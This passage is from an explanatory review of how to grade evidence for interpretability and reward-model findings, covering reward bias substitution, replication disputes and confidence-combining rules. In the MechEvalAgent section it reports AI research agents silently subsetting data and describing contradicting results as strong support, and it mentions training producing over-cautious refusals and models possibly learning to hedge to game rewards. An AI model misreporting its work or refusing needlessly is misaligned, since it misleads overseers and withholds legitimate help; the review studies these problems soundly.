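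π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the trained model's. Suppose the starting model's answers vary in length and confidence following a normal distribution centred on zero with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two features with weights c. Training then shifts the average features by Σc/β.

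Let c = (0.6, 0.4), β = 1, and each feature have variance 1. Removing the length bias changes c to (0, 0.4). The table shows how average confidence changes for different correlations between length and confidence in the starting model.

| Correlation in the starting model | Confidence shift with length bias | Confidence shift without it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

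In the first row, the reward for length held confidence down because longer answers tended to be less confident. Removing that reward quadruples the shift towards confidence, although the weight on confidence stays the same.

The researchers use a construction of this kind to prove that benchmark scores can't always reveal such side effects. They keep the reward model, the edit and the benchmark data the same and change only the starting model. Depending on that model, the edit can succeed without side effects, succeed with one, shift the problem to another bias, or make answers worse. Knowing the true quality of every benchmark answer wouldn't help, because the benchmark doesn't contain the answers that the trained model will write.

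The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. Benchmarks do provide some information. The paper discusses an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which the accuracy of ten reward models on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results when the reward model chose among answers, and 0.61 when a language model was trained on the reward.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the size of the rewards. When Fein and colleagues removed the uncertainty direction from one Skywork model, the average reward gap between good and bad answers fell from 20.2 to 5.2 points, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. By the formula above, dividing every reward by four has the same effect as multiplying β by four, so the language model would learn much less from the edited rewards unless the developer rescaled them.

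### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

*Reward Bias Substitution* looked for substitution in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting.

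| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence at about the original model's level, so the penalty caused the decline. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

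They conclude that training pressure moved from length to confidence, but the evidence for this shift is much weaker than the evidence that accuracy fell. Between no penalty and the strongest one, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19. Lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that increase, and higher confidence for only 0.04. The penalty may have damaged the model's answers to open questions in some other way, while confidence rose slightly. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence had more influence after the penalty. Results at the strongest penalty also varied between runs, with a 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52.

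Other evidence makes substitution plausible. Miao and colleagues trained three other language models with a similar penalty, and quality still declined late in training, this time through over-cautious refusals. *Reward Bias Substitution* also analysed 14,375 chatbot replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a penalty on length could indirectly favour flattery. But the chatbots' separate verdicts on who was at fault had no reliable link with length.

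This experiment is only indirect evidence about removing a length direction. The penalty always favours shorter answers and does not change the reward model's activations, whereas removing the mathematics direction from a newer reward model favours longer answers. The side effects could therefore differ or even be the opposite. Nobody has measured what else a language model would learn from the edited rewards, so the results weaken the proposal to repair working reward models by removing the length direction, but not the finding that this direction affects scores.

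### Language models trained on edited rewards

Shinoda and colleagues trained language models on labels from reward models whose internals they had edited. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how two measures changed when the labels came from an edited reward model instead of the original. The adjusted win rate corrects for answer length.

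| Language model | Source of labels | Win rate (%) | Adjusted win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GRM | 47.5 → 50.1 | 37.5 → 41.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | FsfairX | 49.7 → 51.2 | 37.8 → 39.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GRM | 57.2 → 56.6 | 58.8 → 59.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | FsfairX | 58.6 → 60.5 | 55.3 → 57.8 |

Seven of the eight figures rose, but reduced bias doesn't explain the results for FsfairX. It preferred the longer answer in 63.2 percent of its training pairs before the edit and 63.4 percent after it. Its preferences for paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text also rose slightly. The language models improved anyway, so the gain came from something else or from chance. Shinoda and colleagues report one training run per setting, and differences of two points may be noise. When they left out the edit for exclamation marks, which involved only 100 neurons, Llama's adjusted win rate fell from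 39.5 to 37.1 percent, below the result with no edit.

The case for GRM is stronger. The edit reduced how often GRM preferred the longer answer, from 54.9 to 51.7 percent of pairs, and GRM's labels produced the largest gain in the table.

The study also measured several features besides quality in the trained Gemma models, which is much of what *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends. Adding a simple length penalty to GRM's scores shortened Gemma's answers but raised the average number of exclamation marks from 0.50 to 0.66. After the neuron edit, the average was 0.49. The neuron edit may therefore have fewer side effects, but the counts come from a small set of test questions. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by up to one point in three of the four settings and fell slightly in the fourth. Shinoda and colleagues did not measure sycophancy or stated confidence.

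DPO is also a less demanding test than reinforcement learning. The edited reward model scored five existing answers to each prompt once, so the language model could not learn to exploit the reward model by generating new answers.

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 studies of ways to reduce bias in preference learning, and finds none that measured enough side effects to rule out substitution. The survey covers the study by Fein and colleagues and other methods that use reward models' internals. In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe for sycophancy on the activations and subtracted its output from the score. They then used one reward model's scores to choose among up to 32 answers. As the number of answers grew, sycophantic choices became more common with the original scores and less common with the corrected ones. They did not measure whether the chosen answers were otherwise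 as good. Song and colleagues adjusted rewards using SAE features and reported better results in every combination of models and data they tried, but they reported no measurements of other biases.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 criteria. Without using activations, they built a reward from a weighted sum of 89 of these criteria. They then changed some of the weights in that sum, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and fine-tuned three language models with 12 to 20 billion parameters on the chosen answers.

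The trained models mostly changed as intended. Penalising sycophancy made them much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics absent from training, and changing their political lean had little effect on harmfulness. But a higher weight on fulfilling requests made the answers more helpful and more harmful. These results show that an edit to a reward can carry over to a trained model in a targeted way. They are weak evidence about editing activations, because here the researchers knew what each part of the reward measured.

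### Where each claim's evidence stops

| Claim | Furthest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an uncertainty or position direction reduces that bias | Scores | Worked for uncertainty in all five models and for position in some |
| Removing an agreement direction also removes useful agreement | Scores | Held in most tests |
| Reward models favour the styles of particular language models | Scores | Weak correlations, no intervention |
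| Removing a length direction leads to better answers | Choice among 64 answers | Better for four reward models and worse for one on general requests; little change on mathematics except in DeBERTa |
| Neutralising neurons linked to style improves trained models | Training with DPO | Mostly small gains, one run per setting |
| Penalising length makes a trained model less accurate and more confident | Reinforcement learning | Clear fall in accuracy, small rise in confidence; one reward model, no edit to its internals |

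A training run would be especially informative for the uncertainty direction. After the edit, most of the reward models still tended to prefer direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. A language model trained on those rewards might learn to hedge only when it is likely to be wrong, or it might learn to hedge everywhere because hedging is an easy way to avoid a low score.

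## Replication, and claims that did not hold up

Most findings about how reward models work internally have only one team's experiments behind them. Another team could check a finding in four ways, and researchers call all four "replication".

| Check | What stays the same | What changes | What agreement adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Code, data and model | Who runs it, and on which machine | The published numbers do come from the published code |
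| Reanalysing the model | Model and question | Prompts, type of ablation, metric | The result doesn't depend on one analyst's choices |
| Repeating the study on another model | Method | Model | The claim reaches beyond the model first tested |
| Testing the claim by another method | Claim | Kind of experiment | A flaw in the first method probably didn't produce the result |

A replication that agrees with the original result should raise confidence more when agreement would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose a claim starts with a 50 percent chance of being true. Rerunning the original code repeats any hidden flaw in it, so the rerun might agree 99 percent of the time if the claim is true and 95 percent of the time if it is false. Agreement then raises confidence only to 51 percent. If a different method would agree 80 percent of the time when the claim is true and 20 percent of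 the time when it is false, agreement raises confidence to 80 percent.

A failed rerun is much more informative than a successful one. With the same made-up numbers, it lowers confidence to 17 percent. A failure on another model is harder to interpret, because the claim may be true of the first model but narrower than it sounded.

### Three explanations of one small network

The best-documented dispute is about networks small enough to test on every possible input. Each network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings, or permutations, of a five-item list and must output the single permutation equivalent to applying one after the other.

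Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices. Each permutation can be written as a matrix in several ways, called representations, and multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination, ab. To check a candidate answer c, the network would multiply this result by the matrix that undoes c and add up the numbers on the diagonal. For the representation that mattered most in their main network, the sum equals the number of items left in place, out of five, minus 1. The correct answer puts all five items back in place and gives a sum of 4, while a wrong answer gives at most 2.

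Chughtai and colleagues' evidence looked strong. Two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the network's output scores, and test loss (a measure of error) fell by 70 percent when only the explained part of the scores was kept. The input weights consisted almost entirely of the same two representations. The researchers also extracted matrices for ab from the hidden layer, and the network's performance was destroyed when they removed the parts that their algorithm needs.

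In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 new networks of the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. Nearly every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, one for each coset. A coset here is a set of permutations that share a property, such as all those that move item 1 to position 5.

On their account, a typical neuron sorts each of the two permutations into one of five classes, which score 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The two scores cancel whenever the combined permutation moves one particular item to one particular position. If they don't cancel, the network can rule that placement out. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of an item with a position, are enough to identify the answer.

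Stander and colleagues found no sign of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the representation that records only whether a permutation is odd or even. They saw the pattern in the output scores that Chughtai and colleagues had reported, but explained it as a count of the cosets that the correct answer and the candidate share.

Stander and colleagues then tested their account by changing the networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution cut accuracy to 0 percent, while reversing the signs of both contributions left it at 100 percent, as one would expect if only cancellation matters. The hidden layer normally discards negative sums. When they made it treat negative sums as positive ones, so that it could respond to any failure to cancel, the loss fell almost to zero. They argued that an account based on matrix multiplication would not predict this.

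A third team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), found that both sets of observations were correct. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, they trained 100 networks on the five-item task, and all of them showed both the representations and the cosets. The earlier papers lacked a precise account of how the neurons work together. In the new account, each neuron uses a pair of vectors from a small set whose members the matrices only rearrange, and the network adds up the results for every pair.

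This explained why networks in the first paper learned one representation much more often than another, even though their matrices were the same size. The smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so the network needs at least 25 neurons for one and 100 for the other.

Wu and colleagues also found a way to score explanations. They built an idealised network that works exactly as an explanation describes, then calculated how far its correct answer outscores the best wrong one and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the ideal margin is 5 points and the difference is at most 3, the real network must be right on that input, but there is no such guarantee if the difference could be 6.

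The real networks were 100 percent accurate on average. The coset explanation guaranteed 0 percent accuracy for every network. The new explanation guaranteed 50.4 percent on average, with nearly 100 percent for about half the networks and 0 percent for about half. Computing this guarantee took 0.75 seconds per network, against 2.20 seconds for testing every input, which suggests that the new explanation captures some real regularity. Wu and colleagues then identified networks that departed from their explanation in either of two ways. The guarantee averaged 91.7 percent for the remaining 55 percent of networks, but they had defined those departures only after seeing where the guarantee failed.

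The guarantee of 0 percent does not refute the coset explanation, because Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal description into a calculation, and they accept that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. More damagingly, they repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset explanation cannot hold, and the results pointed the same way. The interventions were therefore weak evidence for the explanation, because they could have come out much the same if it had been wrong.

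The presence claims in both earlier papers held up, as did the finding that removing the relevant parts harms the network. But neither account of the mechanism fully held up. Rerunning the original code would not have revealed any of this.

### Findings that changed with the model or the prompt

*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) gave language models a false statement, such as "The iPhone was developed by Google", and then the start of the same sentence to complete. A model could repeat the false answer or give the true one, and a few attention heads seemed to strongly influence which it gave. A 2025 replication confirmed the main findings in the original models, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found that the heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B. The models were also less likely to give the false answer when the prompt did not repeat the false statement word for word, and ablating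 the heads had little effect in subject areas that were rare in the original data.

In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had used SAEs to find interpretable features in one of its Claude models, and that strengthening or weakening a feature changed the model's behaviour to match. In January 2026 another team repeated the main experiments using publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1. They could also extract features and steer with them, but the steering was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart. This is a good reason not to assume that SAE features will control other models reliably, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's own features are fragile, because both the model and the SAEs were different.

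A claim about introspection has had the most mixed results. In 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that some Claude models can notice changes to their own activations. Lindsey computed a direction for a concept, added it to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial succeeded if the model immediately said yes and named the concept, and remained coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. Other Claude versions did worse, and models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants showed no ability to do this. One reading was that any sufficiently large model develops introspection when it is trained to act as an assistant.

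An independent researcher tested that reading on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open model, and found no successes in 400 trials. Llama wrote normally at low strengths but did not mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. The result is fairly precise for the settings tested. Each combination of concept, strength and prompt format had 20 trials, and if Llama's success rate at any one of them were 20 percent, the chance of seeing no successes there would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent.

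The failure is weaker evidence about Llama in general, because the researcher tried only two concepts, ran the model at reduced numerical precision to save money, and used different software to add the vectors. Any of these could explain the result. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training, but Llama and Claude differ in many other ways.

Other work on open models has found partial signs of the ability. In one replication, models could detect that something was unusual but could not identify the concept. In another study, signs of detection appeared inside the model but faded before the output. According to a reanalysis, apparent introspection in open models comes from greater output uncertainty and contextual clues. None of this overturns the result for Claude, and only Anthropic can repeat that experiment because it requires access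 to the model's activations.

### Whether a rater could have known

In each case, a rater applying the adapted GRADE criteria would have had a reason for caution before the retest.

| Claim | Criterion | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices | Low starting level for a mechanism claim | The ablations did not rule out other ways of combining the same neurons |
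| A few attention heads largely decide between the true and the false answer | Indirectness | Two models and one style of prompt |
| SAE features give reliable control over a model | Indirectness and reporting bias | One company's model, shown mainly through selected examples |
| Large models trained as assistants can introspect | Indirectness | The best results came from two closely related models |

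The agreement between low grades and failed replications is partly hindsight. Nearly every claim about a model's internals rests on a few models and prompts, so a rater could have found similar warning signs in many claims that later held up. A fair test would be to grade many claims before anyone retests them, then check whether those with low grades fail more often.

### Attempts to measure replication

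Joshi and colleagues collected some of the data needed to compare replication with overclaiming. While coding the wording of published claims, they also searched published replications, later papers, forum posts and user-reported code problems for evidence that each claim had replicated. They recorded each claim as replicated, partly replicated, failed or untested. Their analysis script includes tables for the comparison, but these are switched off, and the paper gives no replication rates. Their overclaiming rate measures how claims are worded, so it is not a failure rate.

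The coding also mixed different kinds of replication. Joshi and colleagues classed an evaluation of SAEs as replicated because independent evaluations were consistent with it, which is not the same as repeating the study. A paper can also overclaim even when its findings replicate. They describe one that made overly strong claims about having fully worked out an algorithm, although several groups had replicated its findings.

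AI agents reduce the work of checking whether code runs and reproduces the published numbers. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present MechEvalAgent, which reruns interpretability studies and marks them against a checklist. They tried it on 30 projects: ten in which an AI agent had tried to repeat a known finding, ten in which an AI agent had investigated an open question, and ten with code from human researchers.

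MechEvalAgent found at least one reproducibility failure in 93 percent of the projects. This overstates the problem, because a project counted as failing if it failed any of 11 checks in any of three runs. Checks on code quality failed 60 percent of the time on average, while checks on the replication itself, including whether the results matched, failed 13 percent of the time.

In one important failure, an AI research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full model's, but it had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. In another, an agent trying to reproduce the GPT-2 name circuit wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, even though the circuit had kept −4.2 percent of the model's preference for the correct name, meaning it slightly preferred the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect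 that the agent may have remembered the conclusion from its training data, which is a risk whenever AI is used to replicate well-known findings.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human judges on 81 to 89 percent of the checks, depending on the category. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the judges found, and 51 that they had missed. But the three judges had co-written the paper, and only one of them assessed each project. They also rated MechEvalAgent's work, so no outsider confirmed the 51 extra failures. Some of those 51 reflected different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant.

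A version that could read only the final report agreed with the judges on 26 percent of the reproducibility checks, partly because it was too quick to mark projects as failing. A rater who reads a paper without running its code has similarly limited information.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave their AI system claims from 16 recent papers on the internals of AI models, without the papers or their code, so it had to design its own experiments. Three human experts scored how well it used data, designed experiments, ran them and analysed the results. Its average scores ranged from 83 to 92 percent, about 9 to 13 percent higher than those of Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent.

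These scores measure the quality of the experiments, not how many of the 16 claims held up. A careful experiment that contradicted the original paper could still score well. However, one criterion makes agreement easier, because a system has to give a plausible explanation only if its conclusion differs from the paper's. Counting how often the best-run experiments supported the original claim would be more useful for grading evidence.

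### Why null results go missing

Replications and null results are often too small to make a paper. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), these results end up in forum posts, chat servers, social media threads and private messages, where few people find them and some eventually disappear. For example, the failed test of introspection on Llama appeared on a forum. A rater who searches only published papers may therefore see the original finding without the evidence against it.

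Lan and colleagues propose a shared website where researchers could post replications, criticisms and partial results and update them at any time. It would also track which claims depend on which others, so that doubts about one finding would carry over to the work built on it. They mention Second Look Research, a project that aims to produce open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies in one place. They argue for better organisation but do not estimate how many null results are missing. A website would make shared results easier to find, but it couldn't reveal results that researchers never posted.

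Researchers do publish some disappointing results. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful requests that differed from the training examples. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Such a result is especially valuable because it compares the method with a simpler alternative on a practical task. This case may not be typical, since a well-known laboratory can probably attract readers to a null result more easily than a student can.

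Preregistration lets readers count missing results, as the US Food and Drug Administration's records did for antidepressant trials. Mahale's registered plan let readers see how many of the analyses produced no acceptable circuit. But registration is easier to abuse in interpretability than in medicine, because a researcher can run an experiment in minutes and register it afterwards. Bugaud's rule that researchers must test their predictions on models they have not yet examined makes such abuse harder.

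Automated research could make reporting bias worse. If a finding fails its checks, Mechanist revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again until the conclusion passes or the budget runs out. A reader who sees only the final version can't tell how many attempts came before it. But Mechanist saves its proposals, results and revisions, so its users could publish the failed attempts with almost no extra work.

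### Replication of findings about reward models

Mukherjee and Sitaram provide some independent evidence for Nadaf's claim that attribution is a poor guide to the effects of patching. Their corrected correlation between attribution and causal effect was also weak, but positive, whereas Nadaf's averages were negative.

The length direction has less independent support. *Reward Bias Substitution* reuses the results of Fein and colleagues, so it adds no confirmation. Shinoda and colleagues edited neurons rather than a direction and used different reward models, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the earlier finding.

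None of these studies reruns another team's experiment on the same reward model. Rerunning the length-direction experiment would be fairly easy because its five models are open. A new team could first run the original code, then have a different language model write the wordy answers and compute the direction again. If removing the new direction had the same effect, the finding would not depend on one set of wordy answers. The team could then try the procedure on a reward model built on Gemma, a family Fein and colleagues did not test.

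## Rules for turning the judgments into a confidence level

A rater checks a claim for bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and missing results. A developer deciding whether to edit a reward model needs those five judgments combined into one confidence level. GRADE does this by subtracting levels. Researchers have proposed other rules for interpretability, and the choice of rule can change the confidence level even when everyone agrees on the evidence.

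### Five tiers and a ceiling

Mechanistic Validity, a framework published online in May 2026, covers claims that a circuit performs a particular computation in a model. Raters assess five kinds of validity:

- construct: whether the claim is well defined and could turn out false
- internal: whether experiments show that the circuit causes the behaviour
- external: whether the effect is large enough to matter and holds in other conditions
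- measurement: whether the numbers are reliable
- interpretive: whether the wording fits the evidence

They then place the claim in one of five tiers. Each tier requires everything in the tiers below it.

| Tier | Additional evidence required |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined component, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Ablating the component changes the behaviour more than ablating a random one of the same size, and the effect is not trivial |
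| Mechanistically supported | The component can reproduce the behaviour almost alone, ablating it affects other behaviours much less, and the result holds when researchers vary the prompts, ablation method or random seed |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions find the same mechanism, and it also appears with new prompts or in another size of model |
| Validated (within scope) | Researchers know what every component does, have confirmed a new numerical prediction, and have tested where the mechanism stops working |

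Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* puts probing results and SAE features in the lowest tier, because finding them involves no intervention. It rates most published circuits, including the GPT-2 name circuit, as Causally suggestive. The only Triangulated claim is about induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Both Validated claims are about toy models.

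A claim moves up only when it meets every condition of the next tier, and new evidence can move it down. The weakest kind of validity limits how high a claim can go, so a claim based on unreliable measurements stays at Proposed however strong the rest of its evidence is. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* rejects numerical scores such as 0.73 because they imply too much precision and hide the difference between one good experiment and several independent ones.

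Two verdicts lie outside the tiers. A claim is Underdetermined if the evidence fits several explanations about equally well. For example, a circuit that helps a model complete Python documentation might track variable names, or it might copy whatever appears at a fixed position. Researchers could settle this with prompts for which the two explanations predict different outputs. A claim is Disconfirmed if a specific prediction fails, if the result turns out to be an artefact, or if the thing it names cannot be separated from something else. This verdict is outside the tiers because evidence against a claim is different from a lack of evidence for it.

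### Letter grades from soft logic

In June 2026 Lan and colleagues sketched a way to calculate grades. Their example is the claim that a circuit is minimal, meaning that removing any part of it would harm its performance. They use probabilistic soft logic, in which every statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The researcher enters measurements, such as how far performance drops without each connection. The software then estimates what the researcher didn't measure directly, including how close the circuit is to minimal. The letter grades, from A to E, come with cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60.

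The software makes these estimates by finding the values that break a set of weighted rules least. One rule might be that a circuit is minimal if it is sufficient and has no removable parts. Soft logic gives "a and b" a truth value of max(0, a + b − 1). If "sufficient" has a value of 0.9 and "no removable parts" has 0.8, the combination has 0.7, and giving "minimal" a value below 0.7 adds a penalty. The software can learn the rules' weights from data, but for a confidence grade it would need many claims already known to be true or false, and few such claims exist outside toy networks.

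The letter grade also describes the circuit rather than the strength of the evidence. The example doesn't record how many prompts the researcher used, so a circuit tested on 20 prompts could get an A. Minimality is also unusually hard to establish. According to *The price of knowing how a network computes*, one working circuit proves that a circuit of that size is enough, but proving that no smaller circuit would work requires ruling out every one of them.

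Lan and colleagues want people to treat such scores as suggestions and to check them. They would develop the standards through public review. Anyone could propose a guideline on its own web page, others would argue for or against it using experiments, and the community could revise it at any time. Professional auditors could then consult the arguments as well as the guideline. Lan and colleagues have not yet tried this with users.

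The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues recommends reporting judgments on five dimensions separately instead of combining them: whether attributions match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable the result is, whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether people can use the explanation. This preserves the detail, but every reader has to decide how much a weakness in one dimension matters.

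### One evidence profile, three rules

Suppose a team claims that removing a politeness direction changes which answers a reward model prefers. In 800 pairs of answers, removing that direction reverses 12 percent of preferences, while removing random directions reverses 1 percent. The study has two serious problems. The effect was much smaller on a second set of prompts, and nobody knows why. All the prompts were customer-service questions, but the developer wants to use the model for general conversation.

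Under GRADE, the evidence starts at high confidence because the team measured the effect directly. It drops one level for inconsistency and another for indirectness, so it ends at low confidence.

To compare the weakest-link rule, we can apply it to GRADE's four levels. Each serious problem limits the evidence to moderate, and no problem is worse than serious, so the evidence ends at moderate. The second problem makes no difference. (On Mechanistic Validity's own tiers, the claim would be no higher than Causally suggestive, because the team did not test sufficiency.)

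For a probabilistic combination, a rater estimates the chance that the result would survive each concern. Suppose the estimates are 0.95 for risk of bias, 0.75 for inconsistency, 0.70 for indirectness, 0.95 for imprecision and 0.90 for missing results. If the concerns are independent, the chance that the result survives all of them is

0.95 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.43.

The rater still has to convert 0.43 into a level, which is low if the cut-offs for high, moderate and low are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The number looks more precise than it is. If the rater had guessed 0.80 for both inconsistency and indirectness, the result would have been 0.52, which changes "probably not" to "probably".

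The rules disagree mainly because they treat the relationship between problems differently.

| How the problems are related | Calculation | Chance of surviving all five | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| They overlap as much as possible | Take the lowest estimate | 0.70 | Moderate |
| They are independent | Multiply the estimates | 0.43 | Low |
| No two ever occur together | Subtract the five chances of failure from 1 | 0.25 | Very low |

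The first row, the weakest-link rule, makes sense if, for example, the effect shrank on the second set of prompts because those prompts were less like customer service. Inconsistency and indirectness would then be two signs of one problem, and subtracting a level for each would count it twice. The third row gives the same result as the "and" of soft logic, so a system built on it can give very pessimistic results when a rule combines many conditions. GRADE's subtraction falls between the extremes because it counts every serious problem but ignores small doubts.

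Subtraction fails when a single flaw invalidates the whole experiment. Suppose another study is sound except that its code edited the wrong token, so it never tested the politeness direction. GRADE usually takes off at most two levels for one problem, which would leave the evidence at low and lead to the conclusion that the direction "may" affect preferences. The weakest-link rule and multiplication both give the evidence the lowest rating, which is right because more prompts or a narrower confidence interval can't make up for measuring the wrong thing.

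### Arbitrary thresholds

Any scheme with levels needs thresholds, and Barez and colleagues concede that theirs may lack a theoretical basis. A threshold of 85 percent would separate a circuit that recovers 86 percent of a behaviour from one that recovers 84 percent, though the two hardly differ. Finding out which side of a threshold a claim is on also takes a lot of testing. *The price of knowing how a network computes* finds that the amount of testing needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so a circuit 2 points away needs 25 times as much as one 10 points away.

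Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should set minimum practices, such as testing on representative benchmarks, rather than a universal cut-off for success. Where a cut-off is unavoidable, the rater can base it on the decision at hand and say when a result is close to it. For example, an edit that reverses 3 percent of preferences may be too weak to repair a reward model but strong enough to damage one.

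Requiring everyone to use the same threshold or method would not remove the arbitrariness. Mahale found that most pairs of analyses still disagreed when they used the same metric, the most influential choice in the GPT-2 study. Mahale instead proposes measuring how much a conclusion varies across reasonable analyses and reporting that variation as part of the evidence.

### Disagreement between raters

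Mechanistic Validity grades several claims differently on two of its pages, *Verdicts* and *Case Studies*. *Verdicts* lists GPT-2's circuit for comparing years and a set of heads that suppress copied words as typical of the third tier, while *Case Studies* puts both in the second. *Verdicts* uses the Python circuit to illustrate Underdetermined, but *Case Studies* classes it as Causally suggestive. A supposed circuit for gender bias illustrates one form of disconfirmation in *Verdicts* and is classed as Proposed in *Case Studies*. If a framework's own examples are this hard to place, independent raters will probably disagree too.

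No published study appears to have tested whether independent raters give mechanistic claims the same tier or letter grade. Studies of related judgments suggest that agreement depends on what the raters are judging. Joshi and colleagues had seven language models code claims and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 on the kind of evidence a method provides, but only 0.11 on how confident the models were in their own coding. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026), two people coded 30 abstracts, and their agreement was 0.56 on the type of claim and 0.26 on whether assumptions were disclosed.

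*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports even lower agreement, about 0.06, among people who rated explanations of two neural networks. The paper attributes this to some raters being consistently stricter than others, and notes that 76 to 78 percent of scores were within one point of each other. But the scale had only five points, and for one of the networks the average scores were all close to 4. Two people choosing 3, 4 or 5 at random would be within one point of each other 78 percent of the time, so the 76 to 78 percent figure is not evidence of agreement.

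The best reply to this objection is to ask raters narrower questions. Two people are more likely to agree on whether a study used separate data to choose its layer than on how convincing the study is. A fixed rule can then turn the answers into a level, and if two raters reach different levels, they can find the answer that caused the difference.

There is also no evidence that any of these schemes predicts which interpretability findings will replicate. GRADE has a mixed record at the similar task of predicting whether estimates will stay stable as new trials arrive. Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues found that its predictive validity was low in *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*. *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* found better results for the top level, but the levels below it may be equally unstable. *Increased risks of false-positive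 or false-negative findings are common* cites earlier research in which 20 percent of high-certainty outcomes changed substantially. A grade for a mechanistic claim therefore only summarizes known weaknesses.

### Hidden reasons and empty checklists

Two claims can both be rated "low" for unrelated reasons. One may rest on only 12 prompts, when a researcher could test more in an afternoon, and the other on a model quite unlike the developer's. Mechanistic Validity deals with this by attaching four notes to every verdict, though some readers will still look only at the label. The notes give the strongest evidence, the weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope of the claim.

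It is harder to stop people from satisfying a checklist without understanding the mechanism. Lan and colleagues built a small tool in which a language model reads an explanation of a circuit and looks for evidence on ten points, including necessity, sufficiency and comparison with random baselines. A toy explanation of the GPT-2 name circuit passed eight points and failed two because it did not test several random seeds or explore ties when removing connections. The tool checks only the text, so an author could pass by describing tests that failed or were never run. Bai and colleagues found a report on the same circuit that described results contradicting its claims as strong support for them.

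A rater can answer honestly and still be wrong about the mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes experiments on a brain region involved in the song of zebra finches. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to it recover. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other regions that receive its signals. A rater who saw only the silencing experiment would tick "necessary" and be wrong about what the region does.

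Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a component performs and predict which later quantities should and should not change when they disturb it. They also want researchers to revisit earlier questions as evidence comes in, rather than treat the principles as a static checklist. Lin and Liu propose a compulsory section on assumptions but accept that authors might fill it with boilerplate. They would have reviewers look for assumptions that could fail and for a result that would count against the claim. Both proposals require a rater who understands the experiment, so a form can't replace the rater's judgment. A checklist can still catch omissions, such as a missing random baseline.

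### The adapted scale

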